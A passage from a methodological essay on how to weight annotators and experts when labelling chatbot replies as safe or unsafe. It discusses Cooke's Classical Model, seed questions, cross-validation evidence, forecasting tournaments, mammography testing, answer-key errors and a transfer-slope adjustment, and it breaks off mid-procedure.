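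More precise questions can also remove disagreement that looks like a conflict of outlooks. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had four trained psychology students rate chatbot replies to a simulated user who was becoming psychotic. One item asked whether the chatbot had told the user to stop the conversation and see a professional. Agreement was only 0.17 because raters differed on whether an ordinary referral counted. The researchers split the item in two, and two coders re-rated a 20% sample. Agreement was 0.68 on whether the reply recommended professional help and 0.90 on whether it recommended using chatbots less. The comparison is rough because the number of raters and the statistic both changed, but the improvement is large.

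Splitting helps only if the parts match the reasons people disagree. In a content moderation test, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that answers to six questions about types of toxicity predicted human disagreement with a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Questions about sarcasm, coded language and the target of a comment reached only 0.57.

### Splitting the lithium case

For the lithium reply, the organisers could replace "safe or unsafe?" with a factual question and a value question. The factual question is how likely a person on lithium is to reach a harmful level by following the reply's advice. The value question is how high that risk can be before a reply without a warning counts as unsafe.

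| | Specialist | Generalist 1 | Generalist 2 | Generalist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Highest acceptable risk | 0.5% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Each person's answers fit their original vote. Suppose seed questions about drug risks give the specialist 64% of the weight on the factual question and each generalist 12%. The combined estimate is then 3.3%. The organisers compare this estimate with each annotator's own limit, counting the limits equally. It exceeds all four limits, so the reply is unsafe even by the generalists' standards. An unweighted average of the estimates would be 1.5%, which three of the four annotators would accept.

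Now suppose the specialist had estimated the risk at 1%. They would still vote "unsafe" because of their 0.5% limit, and weighting the whole vote would still make that the label. If the developer splits the questions, the combined estimate is 0.75%, which all three generalists would accept. The specialist's risk estimate still gets extra weight, but their 0.5% limit counts as one vote in four. The developer can store the label as "safe", or keep a 25% probability of "unsafe" to record the panel's disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

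Only the factual question needs pharmacologists, and the four annotators have no special claim to settle the value question. Under Coyne's scheme, the developer could set the limit or put the question to a representative panel, which might include people who take lithium.

The division is never complete. Somebody has to define what level counts as "harmful", and Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague policy often involves a choice of values. An annotator who wants the reply blocked could also exaggerate the risk, although a poor calibration score on the seeds would count against them.

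People may not know their own limits, either. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model to imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may have been rationalisations, but an annotator's stated risk limit could be equally unreliable. The organisers can check by also asking for an overall verdict. If a generalist estimates the risk at 0.2%, accepts anything up to 2% and still calls the reply unsafe, something matters to that person that the two questions didn't cover.

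## Does performance on seed questions persist on new questions in the same field?

Suppose the specialist on the lithium panel gets 18 of 20 seed questions about drug interactions right. Organisers who then give that person extra weight are assuming that the score came mostly from knowledge rather than luck, because only knowledge will carry over to the next hundred questions about drug interactions.

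Most of the direct evidence comes from Classical Model panels, not from annotation projects. Cooke co-wrote four of the studies discussed below, so they are not independent tests of his method. But the data are public, and other researchers have analysed them, sometimes with less favourable results.

### Success on the same questions

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 32 of the 33. With optimised weights, the combined score was typically 3.4 times as high.

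These results provide little evidence about performance on new questions, because the analysts scored the weights on the same seeds they had used to set them. Suppose ten annotators all guess at random on ten yes-or-no seeds. The best of them will get 7.4 right on average, so an analyst who gives that person all the weight can expect 74% accuracy on the seeds but 50% on new questions. Optimising the cutoff on the same seeds adds to this overestimate.

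Performance weights can still score worse than equal weights on the seed questions used to set them. Without optimisation, equal weights had the better calibration score in 30% of the 33 studies. Scoring worse on those questions would therefore count against performance weights, though scoring better is weak evidence for them.

The same limit applies to *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, in which Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tried the method without Cooke as a co-author. They used 13 predictions that 58 experts in eight groups had made about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. The median group had a calibration score of 0.36 with either equal or optimised weights. Optimised weights raised its information score from 1.14 to about 1.6, but in some groups they made the best estimates less accurate than those of the median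 individual. The researchers conclude that performance weights can help but that nobody can guarantee it in advance. They also point out that they had no separate questions for a proper test.

### Leaving out one question at a time

The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions for testing. Robert Clemen proposed the simplest version in 2008. The analyst removes one seed question, sets the weights with the rest, predicts the answer to the removed question, and repeats this for every seed question.

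Clemen tried this on 14 studies, which he had not chosen at random, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least nine about 21% of the time, so the result is not significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but it disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40. The later paper, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009), reports that the score for performance weights fell considerably on held-back questions and no longer clearly beat the score for equal weights. Lin and Cheng question whether seed questions are worth the effort. Both methods did significantly better than relying on the single best expert, which is a problem for optimised weights because they often give one person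 all the weight.

Colson and Cooke dispute these figures. Some of Lin and Cheng's values differ greatly from those Cooke and Goossens had published for the same studies, and Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software.

Cooke also objects to the test itself, and he illustrates the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times. If the analyst weights the experts by how well their forecasts fit the results, each gets half the weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Now the analyst removes one of the tails. The first expert's forecast fits the other nine tosses four times as well as the second's, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to

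0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

The analyst then scores this forecast on the removed tails toss. The reverse happens with each heads toss. Over all ten tosses, the results are only about a hundredth as probable under these forecasts as under the original 50%. Removing a question always shifts weight towards the experts who did badly on it.

The example is correct, but it depends on the coin landing heads exactly half the time. If a fair coin lands heads seven times in ten, the same test favours performance weights by a factor of 1.6, although 50% is still the right forecast. Averaged over every possible sequence of tosses, the test correctly measures how well weights from nine tosses predict the tenth. So when the score is a sum over questions, leaving one question out isn't biased against performance weights in general.

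The objection is stronger for the calibration score, which is computed from a whole set of predictions. Each prediction comes from a slightly different set of weights, and each set is biased away from the answer it has to predict. These errors can accumulate, which would not happen on new questions. Removing one seed can also change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, so the test may evaluate weights very different from those the panel would use. Cooke rightly treats this as a defect of the test, but weights that change so much because of one question also depend a lot on luck.

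### Holding back more of the seeds

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by holding back several seeds at once. Cooke took the 13 older panels with at least 16 seeds, divided each panel's seeds in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

In 2014, Justin Eggstaff and two co-authors tested every possible division of the seeds in 62 studies. A study with ten seeds allows 1,022 divisions, and one with 17 allows 131,070. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of the 62 studies. (One co-author, Thomas Mazzuchi, later wrote with Cooke.) Colson and Cooke checked Eggstaff's code against the standard software, corrected some small errors and applied it to their own 33 studies. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean of the ratio of the combined score with performance weights to the combined score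 with equal weights.

| Share of seeds used to set the weights | Studies won by performance weights | Typical ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 of 33 | 1.53 |
| All, with no new questions | 32 of 33 | 3.36 |

Colson and Cooke base their main conclusion on the 80% row, where performance weights won 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least that many less than once in a thousand tries. Colson and Cooke prefer 80% because weights based on fewer seeds fluctuate a great deal, and because weights based on 80% of the seeds resemble those from the full set. These reasons are sensible, but the choice makes the result stronger. With an average over all the training sizes, as in earlier papers, performance weights won 23 of the 33 studies, which would happen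 by chance about 2% of the time.

The typical advantage falls from a factor of 3.36 on the same questions to 1.44 on held-back ones. Some of this drop comes from the short test, since two or three questions can't separate good calibration from bad as sharply as ten can. The rest is presumably luck that was mistaken for skill in the original comparison.

The ratio also varied widely between studies, from 0.44 to 7.5 at 80%. The worst result came from a study called San Diego, where performance weights clearly won on the seeds used to set them, with a combined score of 0.61 against 0.36. But they lost on held-back seeds at every training size, so an organiser who looked only at the original scores would have chosen the wrong method.

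The best predictor of where performance weights would do well was the calibration score of the panel's best expert, with a correlation of 0.50. The number of experts and the number of seeds didn't predict it. When the best expert's score was above 0.05, the typical ratio was 1.54, and otherwise it was 1.14. This makes sense, since weights can't help much if the panel has no good expert to favour. But the best expert's score came from all the seeds, including those that Colson and Cooke held back, so some of the correlation is automatic.

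*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) updates the analysis to cover 49 studies, including the original 33. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, again with 80% of the seeds setting the weights. The weights were often very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, there were 560 ways to choose the 13 seeds that set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these, and seven of the eight received no weight in some and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the test supports the method of weighting, not the particular weights from any one panel.

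### Precision against calibration

The combined score hides a trade. On held-back questions, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights, but when 80% of the seeds set the weights, their calibration score was only about 75% as high. Multiplying the two ratios gives

2 × 0.75 = 1.5

which is close to the 1.44 in the table. Performance weights therefore win because their ranges are narrower, even though those ranges match the truth less well.

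Whether performance weighting is better overall depends on how much calibration matters. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of calibration modest because calibration scores vary much more than this within a panel, while doubling the information roughly halves the width of a 90% range. But the Classical Model's method of multiplying the two scores is only one way to combine them. Squaring the calibration score first would shrink the advantage to 2 × 0.75² ≈ 1.1, and cubing it would make equal weights score higher. A hospital choosing a maximum dose might well prefer the wider range, which is less likely to exclude the true value.

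The calibration scores need careful interpretation because the tests are so short. If a study uses eight of its ten seed questions to set the weights, only two remain for the test. On two questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.56 on average. A forecaster whose ranges are so wide that they always contain the truth averages 0.65, if the truth falls equally often above and below the median. Such a short test therefore probably overstates the calibration of equal weights, which tend to produce wide ranges. In the 49 studies, equal weights averaged 0.54 and performance weights averaged 0.43. The second figure suggests that performance-weighted ranges are somewhat too narrow on new questions, but not severely.

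A class label has no range to narrow. The nearest equivalent is a soft label further from 50%, such as 90% "unsafe" instead of 70%, which helps a developer only if the extra confidence is justified. For hard labels, the distance between the combination's median and the truth is a more relevant measure. Eggstaff and his co-authors found that performance weights gave the closer median in 74% of about 75 million predictions on held-back questions. These predictions are not independent, since they reuse the same 62 studies, and studies with many seeds supply most of them. Still, 74% is a large majority, even though the Classical Model isn't designed to reward accurate medians.

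Cooke and colleagues measured the size of the improvement, but only on the seed questions used to set the weights. They compared three estimates on 570 questions. The simple average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of their performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as far as the median of their equally weighted distributions. Performance weighting therefore cut the typical error by about 12% compared with equal weighting. Combining whole distributions instead of averaging medians gave a larger gain and requires no seed questions. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the weighted and unweighted combinations of their distributions both came close to 200.

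### The random expert hypothesis

In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. The score falls steeply with every extra miss, so this ratio doesn't prove that some experts are better than others. A sceptic could argue that the gaps came from tiredness, distraction or an unlucky choice of questions, which Cooke and his co-authors call the random expert hypothesis.

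Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, describe a test of it, which they applied to the calibration scores in 44 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to the combined score and to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions. (They dropped four experts who had skipped some questions.) The test works by scrambling each panel:

1. For each seed, shuffle the experts' answers and deal them out again, so that "scrambled expert 1" might get Ana's answer to the first question and Ben's answer to the second.
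2. Score the scrambled experts as if they were real people, and record figures for the panel such as the average, best and worst scores.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. See where the real panel's figures fall among the 1,000 scrambled ones.

In the earlier fictional panel, Expert A missed all five true values, while B missed one and C missed two. Scrambling would probably spread these eight misses more evenly among three people, so nobody would stand out as A did. If real experts differed only by luck, real panels should look no more uneven than scrambled ones.

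The real panels looked much more uneven than the scrambled ones. The real panel's average calibration score was above the median of the scrambled averages in 42 of the 49 studies. It was in the top 5% in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a departure this large across all the studies about three times in a trillion.

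The evidence was stronger for the worst experts than for the best. Scrambled panels rarely contained anyone as bad as the worst real expert, but somewhat more often contained someone as good as the best. This suggests that seed questions are more useful for identifying experts to exclude than for choosing a single expert to trust.

Some panels may have no lasting differences in performance between experts. Cooke and colleagues estimate that this is true of about a fifth of panels, because the p-values from the 49 studies add up to 10.6. But the p-value for such a panel averages 0.5, so about 21 of them could produce that total if the other p-values were close to zero. The data are therefore compatible with a share of around two fifths.

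The test also shows only that each person's performance is consistent within one session. An expert who is ill that day and does badly throughout would count as persistently bad. This hardly matters to a panel that answers its seed and target questions in the same sitting, but it matters to a company that tests annotators in January and uses the weights all year. The consistency may also come from a habit of stating ranges that are too narrow, which would lower someone's calibration score on any subject. Annotators who only choose labels never state a range, so that habit can't explain differences in their performance.

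Finally, performance weights help only if the differences between experts are both persistent and large enough. A panel whose members are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time has lasting differences, yet, as shown earlier, a simple majority vote is already the best rule for it. Someone can therefore reject the random expert hypothesis and still think equal weights are at least as good, although Cooke and colleagues argue that this view requires the hypothesis and that rejecting the hypothesis refutes it.

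### When the question matters more than the expert

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, report a result that seems to be evidence against persistence. For every answer in the 2018 ice-sheet study, they recorded the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these percentiles, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. Questions also explained more of the variation than experts did across the 23 studies with at least ten experts and ten seed questions.

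For each of the 20 experts, the truth fell between the 40th and 57th percentile on average over all 16 questions. When averaged over the experts instead, it fell at the 11th percentile for one question and above the 94th for two others, because nearly all the experts were wrong in the same direction on those three questions.

This result does not show that experts are equally good, because the calculation detects an expert's tendency to guess too high or too low but not overconfidence. If the truth falls at the 1st percentile of an expert's distribution on half the questions and at the 99th on the other half, the average is 50, the same as for a perfectly calibrated expert. Nane and Cooke can therefore report this result and still reject the random expert hypothesis on the same data.

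It does show how large experts' shared errors can be, and weighting annotators can't correct those. An expert's score also depends heavily on which questions the organisers ask, so annotators who answer different seed questions are hard to compare unless someone adjusts for difficulty.

Nane and Cooke also ran the scrambling test on the errors in experts' medians, as a percentage of the true value. In 38 of the 49 studies, the most accurate real expert had a smaller error than the middle result from the scrambled panels, which would be very unlikely by chance. This persistence is encouraging, because accuracy of this kind is closer to what label annotators need. But most of the experts with accurate medians did not have good calibration scores. The rank correlation between calibration and error was only −0.25, and half of the experts who were the most accurate on their panels had a calibration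 score of about 0.02 or lower. Organisers who want correct labels should therefore score annotators on correct labels rather than on calibration.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide longer records than expert panels. From 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran contests in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts. Organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. After each season, the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ranked its forecasters and grouped the top 2% together as "superforecasters".

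*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gathers 89 correlations between forecasters' accuracy and its possible predictors. Atanasov and Himmelstein had both worked on forecasting tournaments. The table gives the size of some of these correlations, and a larger number means the predictor tracks accuracy more closely.

| What organisers know about a forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
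|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Accuracy ranking in the previous season | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Closeness to the group's forecasts on other questions | about 0.44 |
| Habit of revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Tests of numerical reasoning | 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Tests of political knowledge | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Level of education | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Academic citation record | 0 to 0.15 |

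Past accuracy is among the best predictors, and credentials are among the worst. Yet correlations of this size leave plenty of room for upsets. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two sets of questions is r, the person who does better on one set also does better on the other with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For the season-to-season correlations of 0.37 and 0.44, that is 62% and 65% of pairs. For 0.75 it is 77%.

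For the 0.75 figure, researchers randomly split the questions of 515 forecasters into two halves of about 21 questions each. Both halves covered the same period, so they reflect each person's effort and habits at the time. The lower figures compare different seasons. Different scoring methods explain some of the gap, but skill may also fade or change over time. If it does, organisers should keep adding new seed questions instead of relying on an entrance test.

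Part of a forecaster's record may also reflect when they answered. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) point out in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that forecasting becomes easier as an event approaches, and that participants choose which questions to answer and when. After adjusting for timing and difficulty, the researchers still found that past accuracy predicted future accuracy. Traits measured beforehand, especially intelligence, helped predict accuracy when forecasters had little or no record, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated. This supports keeping new recruits' weights closer to equal until they have a record.

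Choosing a group by past accuracy doesn't always produce a clear gain. Hanea and colleagues, whose team took part in the same IARPA contest, put the previous year's most accurate participants into a group of about ten without telling them. That group did better than the others in every year they tried it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Good Judgment Project could choose its top 2% from thousands of people, whereas the best of a project's four annotators may be only slightly better than the rest.

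No tournament or Classical Model study tested people on a task as simple as marking a reply "safe" or "unsafe". The crowd experiment on factual claims comes closer, but the personal corrections that helped there used 600 known answers, while most expert panels answer only about ten seed questions.

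## Do seed questions measure expertise on the cases being labelled?

Seed questions need settled answers, but developers most need labels for cases that have none. If a standard reference warns against taking ibuprofen with lithium, a developer can look it up. An expert is more useful for judging a reply about a newly approved drug, or a reply to someone on lithium with early kidney disease who asks whether one ibuprofen tablet matters. An annotator who has memorised the reference will do well on the seeds and any others like them, but may judge replies about the new drug poorly.

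Organisers often widen this gap by keeping only seed questions on which the reference experts agree, and those tend to be the easy ones. Experts tend to disagree on the same cases as language models do, so an answer key that drops every disputed item will contain too few difficult cases.

### Four types of seed question

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by timing. The timing categories are predictions, whose answers nobody knows when the experts respond, and retrodictions, which already have answers that the experts shouldn't know.

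| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same field as the target cases | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent field | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

For a panel that labels replies about lithium and painkillers, a same-field prediction might concern a trial of that combination with results due next month. A same-field retrodiction would use unpublished results from a hospital's lithium patients. An adjacent prediction would concern a forthcoming trial of painkillers with blood thinners, and an adjacent retrodiction would concern an old trial of those same drugs.

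Predictions rank highest because nobody can remember or look up the answer. In Hanea and Nane's example, experts meet in November 2019 and estimate vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish that December. Such timing is rare, so most panels use one of the two middle options.

Whether a seed question counts as same-field or adjacent depends on the target question. Seeds drawn from confidential reports of salmonella in Dutch provinces are same-field for questions about those provinces, but arguably adjacent for questions about the whole country. When analysts needed estimates for a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, they had no data on that pairing, so they asked seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Organisers could write seeds for drug pairs in the same way, by changing one drug at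 a time.

*Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways* used 14 seed questions built from unpublished data, including the earlier one about salmonella in ground beef. The seeds covered disease surveillance, eating habits, and pathogens in food and water. The panel's actual task was to estimate how much illness reaches Americans through food, water and other routes. An expert could know all the seed topics and still misjudge how to combine that knowledge into an estimate.

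### Seeds from the wrong field

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested what happens when many of the seeds are irrelevant, meaning that analysts would normally consider them outside the field of the target questions. They set Classical Model weights using relevant or irrelevant seeds, then compared the results with equal weights on questions not used to set the weights.

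Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score but not on calibration. Relevant and irrelevant seed questions produced weights that performed about equally well. This is some evidence against the idea that the weights measure knowledge of a field, because seed questions from that field should then produce better weights.

The weighted combinations weren't better calibrated than the equal-weight ones. This suggests that the weights don't measure a general skill that would show on any subject, such as knowing how wide to make a range.

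As in Colson and Cooke's tests on held-back questions, the advantage must come from narrower ranges. The small number of experts used is a better explanation for this than their expertise. Performance weights often leave only one or two experts with any influence, and combining two people's distributions usually gives a narrower result than combining ten, whoever the two are. Random weights might produce some of the same gain. Researchers could check by shuffling the weights among the experts and seeing how much of the advantage remains.

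Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who can't find relevant seed questions to use equal weights and try to improve the judgments by other means. Experts in the study could not adapt their knowledge to vastly different fields, and their scores on the questions that set the weights were a poor guide to their performance on new irrelevant questions. An organiser could therefore be reassured by seed results that are a poor indication of how the experts will perform on other questions.

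The advice seems sound for annotation, because a gain from narrower ranges doesn't help with class labels. Relevance could still matter, since a real difference could be too small for the study to detect. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) lists what makes a good seed question among the field's open problems.

### Test mammograms and real ones

Breast screening in the UK allows a more direct comparison between test scores and real work. Staff who read screening mammograms take part every year in a testing scheme called PERFORMS, and a national database records how they perform at work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) matched the test scores to the work records for 447 readers over three years.

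The test score was the area under the curve, roughly the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Chen and colleagues divided the readers into four groups by how often they detected cancer and recalled women for more tests in their real work. Readers who missed few cancers in that work scored significantly higher on the test than readers who were weak at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women.

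The published test statistic, F(3, 443) = 5.61, also shows how large the differences were. The share of the variation in test scores that lies between the four groups is

3 × 5.61 / (3 × 5.61 + 443) = 3.7%

The measured relationship is small, though the true one is probably stronger. Four groups are a crude summary of performance, and cancers are rare enough in screening that chance still has a considerable effect on three years of results. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between breast screening readers’ real-life performance and their associated performance*, mention an earlier regional study that found a strong correlation for cancer detection.

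*Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) cites recent work as showing that the scheme accurately reflects real reading performance. The 2019 result alone doesn't support so strong a claim. It also comes from favourable conditions, because the test uses the same kind of image and the same decision as the job. The main difference is that each set of 60 cases contains more difficult cancers than a reader would normally meet.

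### Skill in another format

Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which experts gave percentiles for single quantities and also judged how strongly pairs of quantities depend on each other. Performance on the two tasks was negatively related, so weights based on one would have favoured people who did worse on the other. These are only two studies, and neither task resembles labelling, but they give no reason to assume that skill at one task carries over to another.

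A quiz about a subject may also be a poor measure of how well people judge cases. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people predicted whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. Their overall scores on a background quiz did not convincingly predict their accuracy. The questions on statistical concepts seemed to predict it better than those on familiarity with research about research, and scores on a separate numeracy test correlated moderately with accuracy. These results were exploratory and had wide margins of error.

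An annotator who answers "yes" when a quiz asks whether ibuprofen affects lithium levels may still miss the interaction in a long, friendly reply about back pain, because nothing in the reply prompts them to think of it. Seed questions for this work should be whole replies, with the same instructions as the target cases.

### Easy questions, memory and looking things up

Hemming and colleagues say a good seed question should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert couldn't form a reasonable judgment. They also want at least two people who know the field to review each question.

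Very easy seeds waste time and can produce the wrong weights for hard cases. Suppose the specialist gets 99% of easy seeds right and each generalist gets 95%, but their true accuracies on hard lithium cases are 85% and 40%. The seeds give the specialist a log-odds weight of 4.60 and each generalist 2.94, so any two generalists who agree can outvote the specialist. On the hard cases, a generalist's vote should have a weight of −0.41, because it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the seeds are far too hard, everyone guesses and the scores mostly reflect luck.

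A seed question can be hard and still test only memory for facts, which Hanea and Nane warn against. They want questions that make experts combine several sources of uncertainty, as the target cases do. For example, an annotator can answer "Does ibuprofen raise lithium levels?" from memory, but to judge whether a particular reply is safe for a 70-year-old who takes lithium and drinks little water, they must also judge how much that fact matters.

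Annotators may also recognise seeds, especially retrodictions that resemble textbook cases, and take unusual care over them. The score then reflects their best work rather than their usual work. Mixing seeds randomly among the target cases helps. Retiring old seeds also helps, because people who do the same job can share answers.

Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator join experts by video call when they work remotely on questions whose answers already exist. That is practical for ten volcanologists but hardly for a thousand annotators. Annotators who may consult references on the target cases should also be free to consult them on the seeds. But if a reference contains the seed's answer and not the target's, the score measures how well the annotator searches.

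Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem when they tested AI agents on theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for questions whose answers were known, easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Many took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed some of its parameters. Organisers could do the same with a published drug interaction by changing the dose or the patient's kidney function.

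Most agents' accuracy hardly changed when web access was blocked, and the best one solved 46 of the 50 problems instead of 49. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. People remember much less, but a specialist who has read the relevant paper can also answer from memory in a supervised test.

### Errors in the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* also shows that errors in the answer key can lower a very good answerer's score. Its best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, ended with one failure in 50. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

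Other physics tests had the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent errors by a slightly older OpenAI model on six benchmarks.

| Source of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 | 31% |
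| Genuine mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

In one case, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, and an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), which is equal. This problem doesn't arise with class labels, but it does with written explanations, because two annotators can make the same claim in different words. The reviewers threw out 86 of 202 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used benchmark, as flawed. They examined only questions that the model had repeatedly failed, so they would have missed any where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

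Keys for drug interactions may well be more reliable than keys for research physics. But the better an annotator is, the larger the share of their recorded mistakes that are actually errors in the key. If a two-label key is wrong on a random 5% of seeds, key errors account for half of the recorded mistakes of an annotator who is right 95% of the time, and about 7% for one who is right 60% of the time.

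Errors in the answer key do more damage when they follow a common misconception than when they are random. Suppose a generalist wrote the key and got three of the 20 seed questions wrong. A specialist who answers all 20 correctly scores 17. A second generalist who answers 12 correctly and shares the key's three mistakes scores 15. With the earlier correction for short tests, the specialist's weight is 1.50 and the second generalist's is 0.98, so two such generalists can outvote the specialist. With a correct key, the specialist would have outvoted eight of them.

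Organisers should therefore recheck the key wherever a high scorer disagrees with it, preferably after reading that person's explanation. They should also recheck some answers that match the key, because otherwise only high scorers get their marks corrected, which biases the scores in their favour. If a question turns out to be ambiguous, organisers can accept more than one answer, as Chandra and colleagues did for two problems.

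### Credentials, citations and reputation

Organisers could avoid these problems by weighting people on their qualifications or standing, but the evidence for doing so is poor. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts ranked one another consistently, but their rankings predicted performance poorly.

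The reef predictions discussed earlier gave similar results. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants answered before any discussion. Their title, age, affiliation and previous work as advisers made no clear difference to the accuracy, calibration or informativeness of these answers. The 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

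The replicability study found no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience. However, more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim lay outside their field. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, and that one should look at a forecaster's record. Hanea and colleagues advise basing weights only on past performance at similar tasks, not on self-ratings, peer ratings or citation counts.

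Most of these studies compare people who already have some claim to expertise, so they can't show that training is useless. Among pharmacologists, one more degree may not help organisers distinguish between them, but the difference between a pharmacologist and someone with no medical training is still large. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that 59 new mammogram readers detected 72% of the cancers in a difficult test set, while 726 experienced readers detected 86%.

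Credentials are therefore more useful for recruiting a panel than for weighting its members. The foodborne illness study chose its experts partly by education, work history and experience with each pathogen. It did not use publication records to decide eligibility, because that would have excluded good experts who seldom publish.

### Discounting the score

Organisers don't have to choose between trusting a seed score completely and ignoring it. They can estimate a transfer slope β, which is how much of a difference in seed performance carries over to the target cases. If s is an annotator's seed score in log-odds and s̄ is the average for the whole pool of annotators, the discounted weight is

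w = s̄ + β(s − s̄)

Suppose the pool averages 0.8, which corresponds to 69% accuracy, and the specialist scores 2.2, or 90%. With a slope of 0.5, the specialist's weight is

0.8 + 0.5 × (2.2 − 0.8) = 1.5

which corresponds to 82%. A slope of 1 leaves the seed score as it was. A slope of 0 gives everyone 0.8, so the weights are equal.

This differs from the shrinkage that corrects for luck in a short test. That correction gets smaller as people answer more seed questions, but adding more textbook questions doesn't make textbook knowledge more relevant to a new drug.

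The slope can determine the label. In the lithium panel, each generalist is right on 60% of seeds, which gives a score of 0.41. These results hold if the two labels are equally likely beforehand and the annotators make their mistakes independently.

| Transfer slope | Specialist's weight | Three generalists' combined weight | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 42% |
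| 0.8 | 1.92 | 1.45 | 61% |
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.22 | 73% |

The label changes from "safe" to "unsafe" at a slope of about 0.62, so someone should side with the specialist over the generalists only if they believe that more than about 62% of the specialist's advantage carries over.

The table assumes that the pool is as accurate on the target cases as on the seeds. If the targets are harder, the first s̄ in the formula should be the pool's lower average accuracy on the targets. If that average is 60% and the slope is 0.5, the specialist's vote has a weight of 1.10 and the three generalists' votes have a combined weight of 0.62. The probability of "unsafe" then rises from 42% to 62%, because the lower average reduces the generalists' combined weight by more than the specialist's.

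A slope can also exceed 1. In the earlier example of very easy seeds, the specialist led each generalist by 1.66 in log-odds on the seeds and by 2.14 on the hard cases, so the slope was 1.3.

### How to measure the slope

Nobody can read the slope off the seeds themselves. Organisers need target cases that are unsettled when annotators label them and settled later, such as replies about drug combinations in trials that haven't reported, or legal advice that depends on a pending appeal. The test would work like this:

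1. Annotators answer the usual seeds, which give each person a score.
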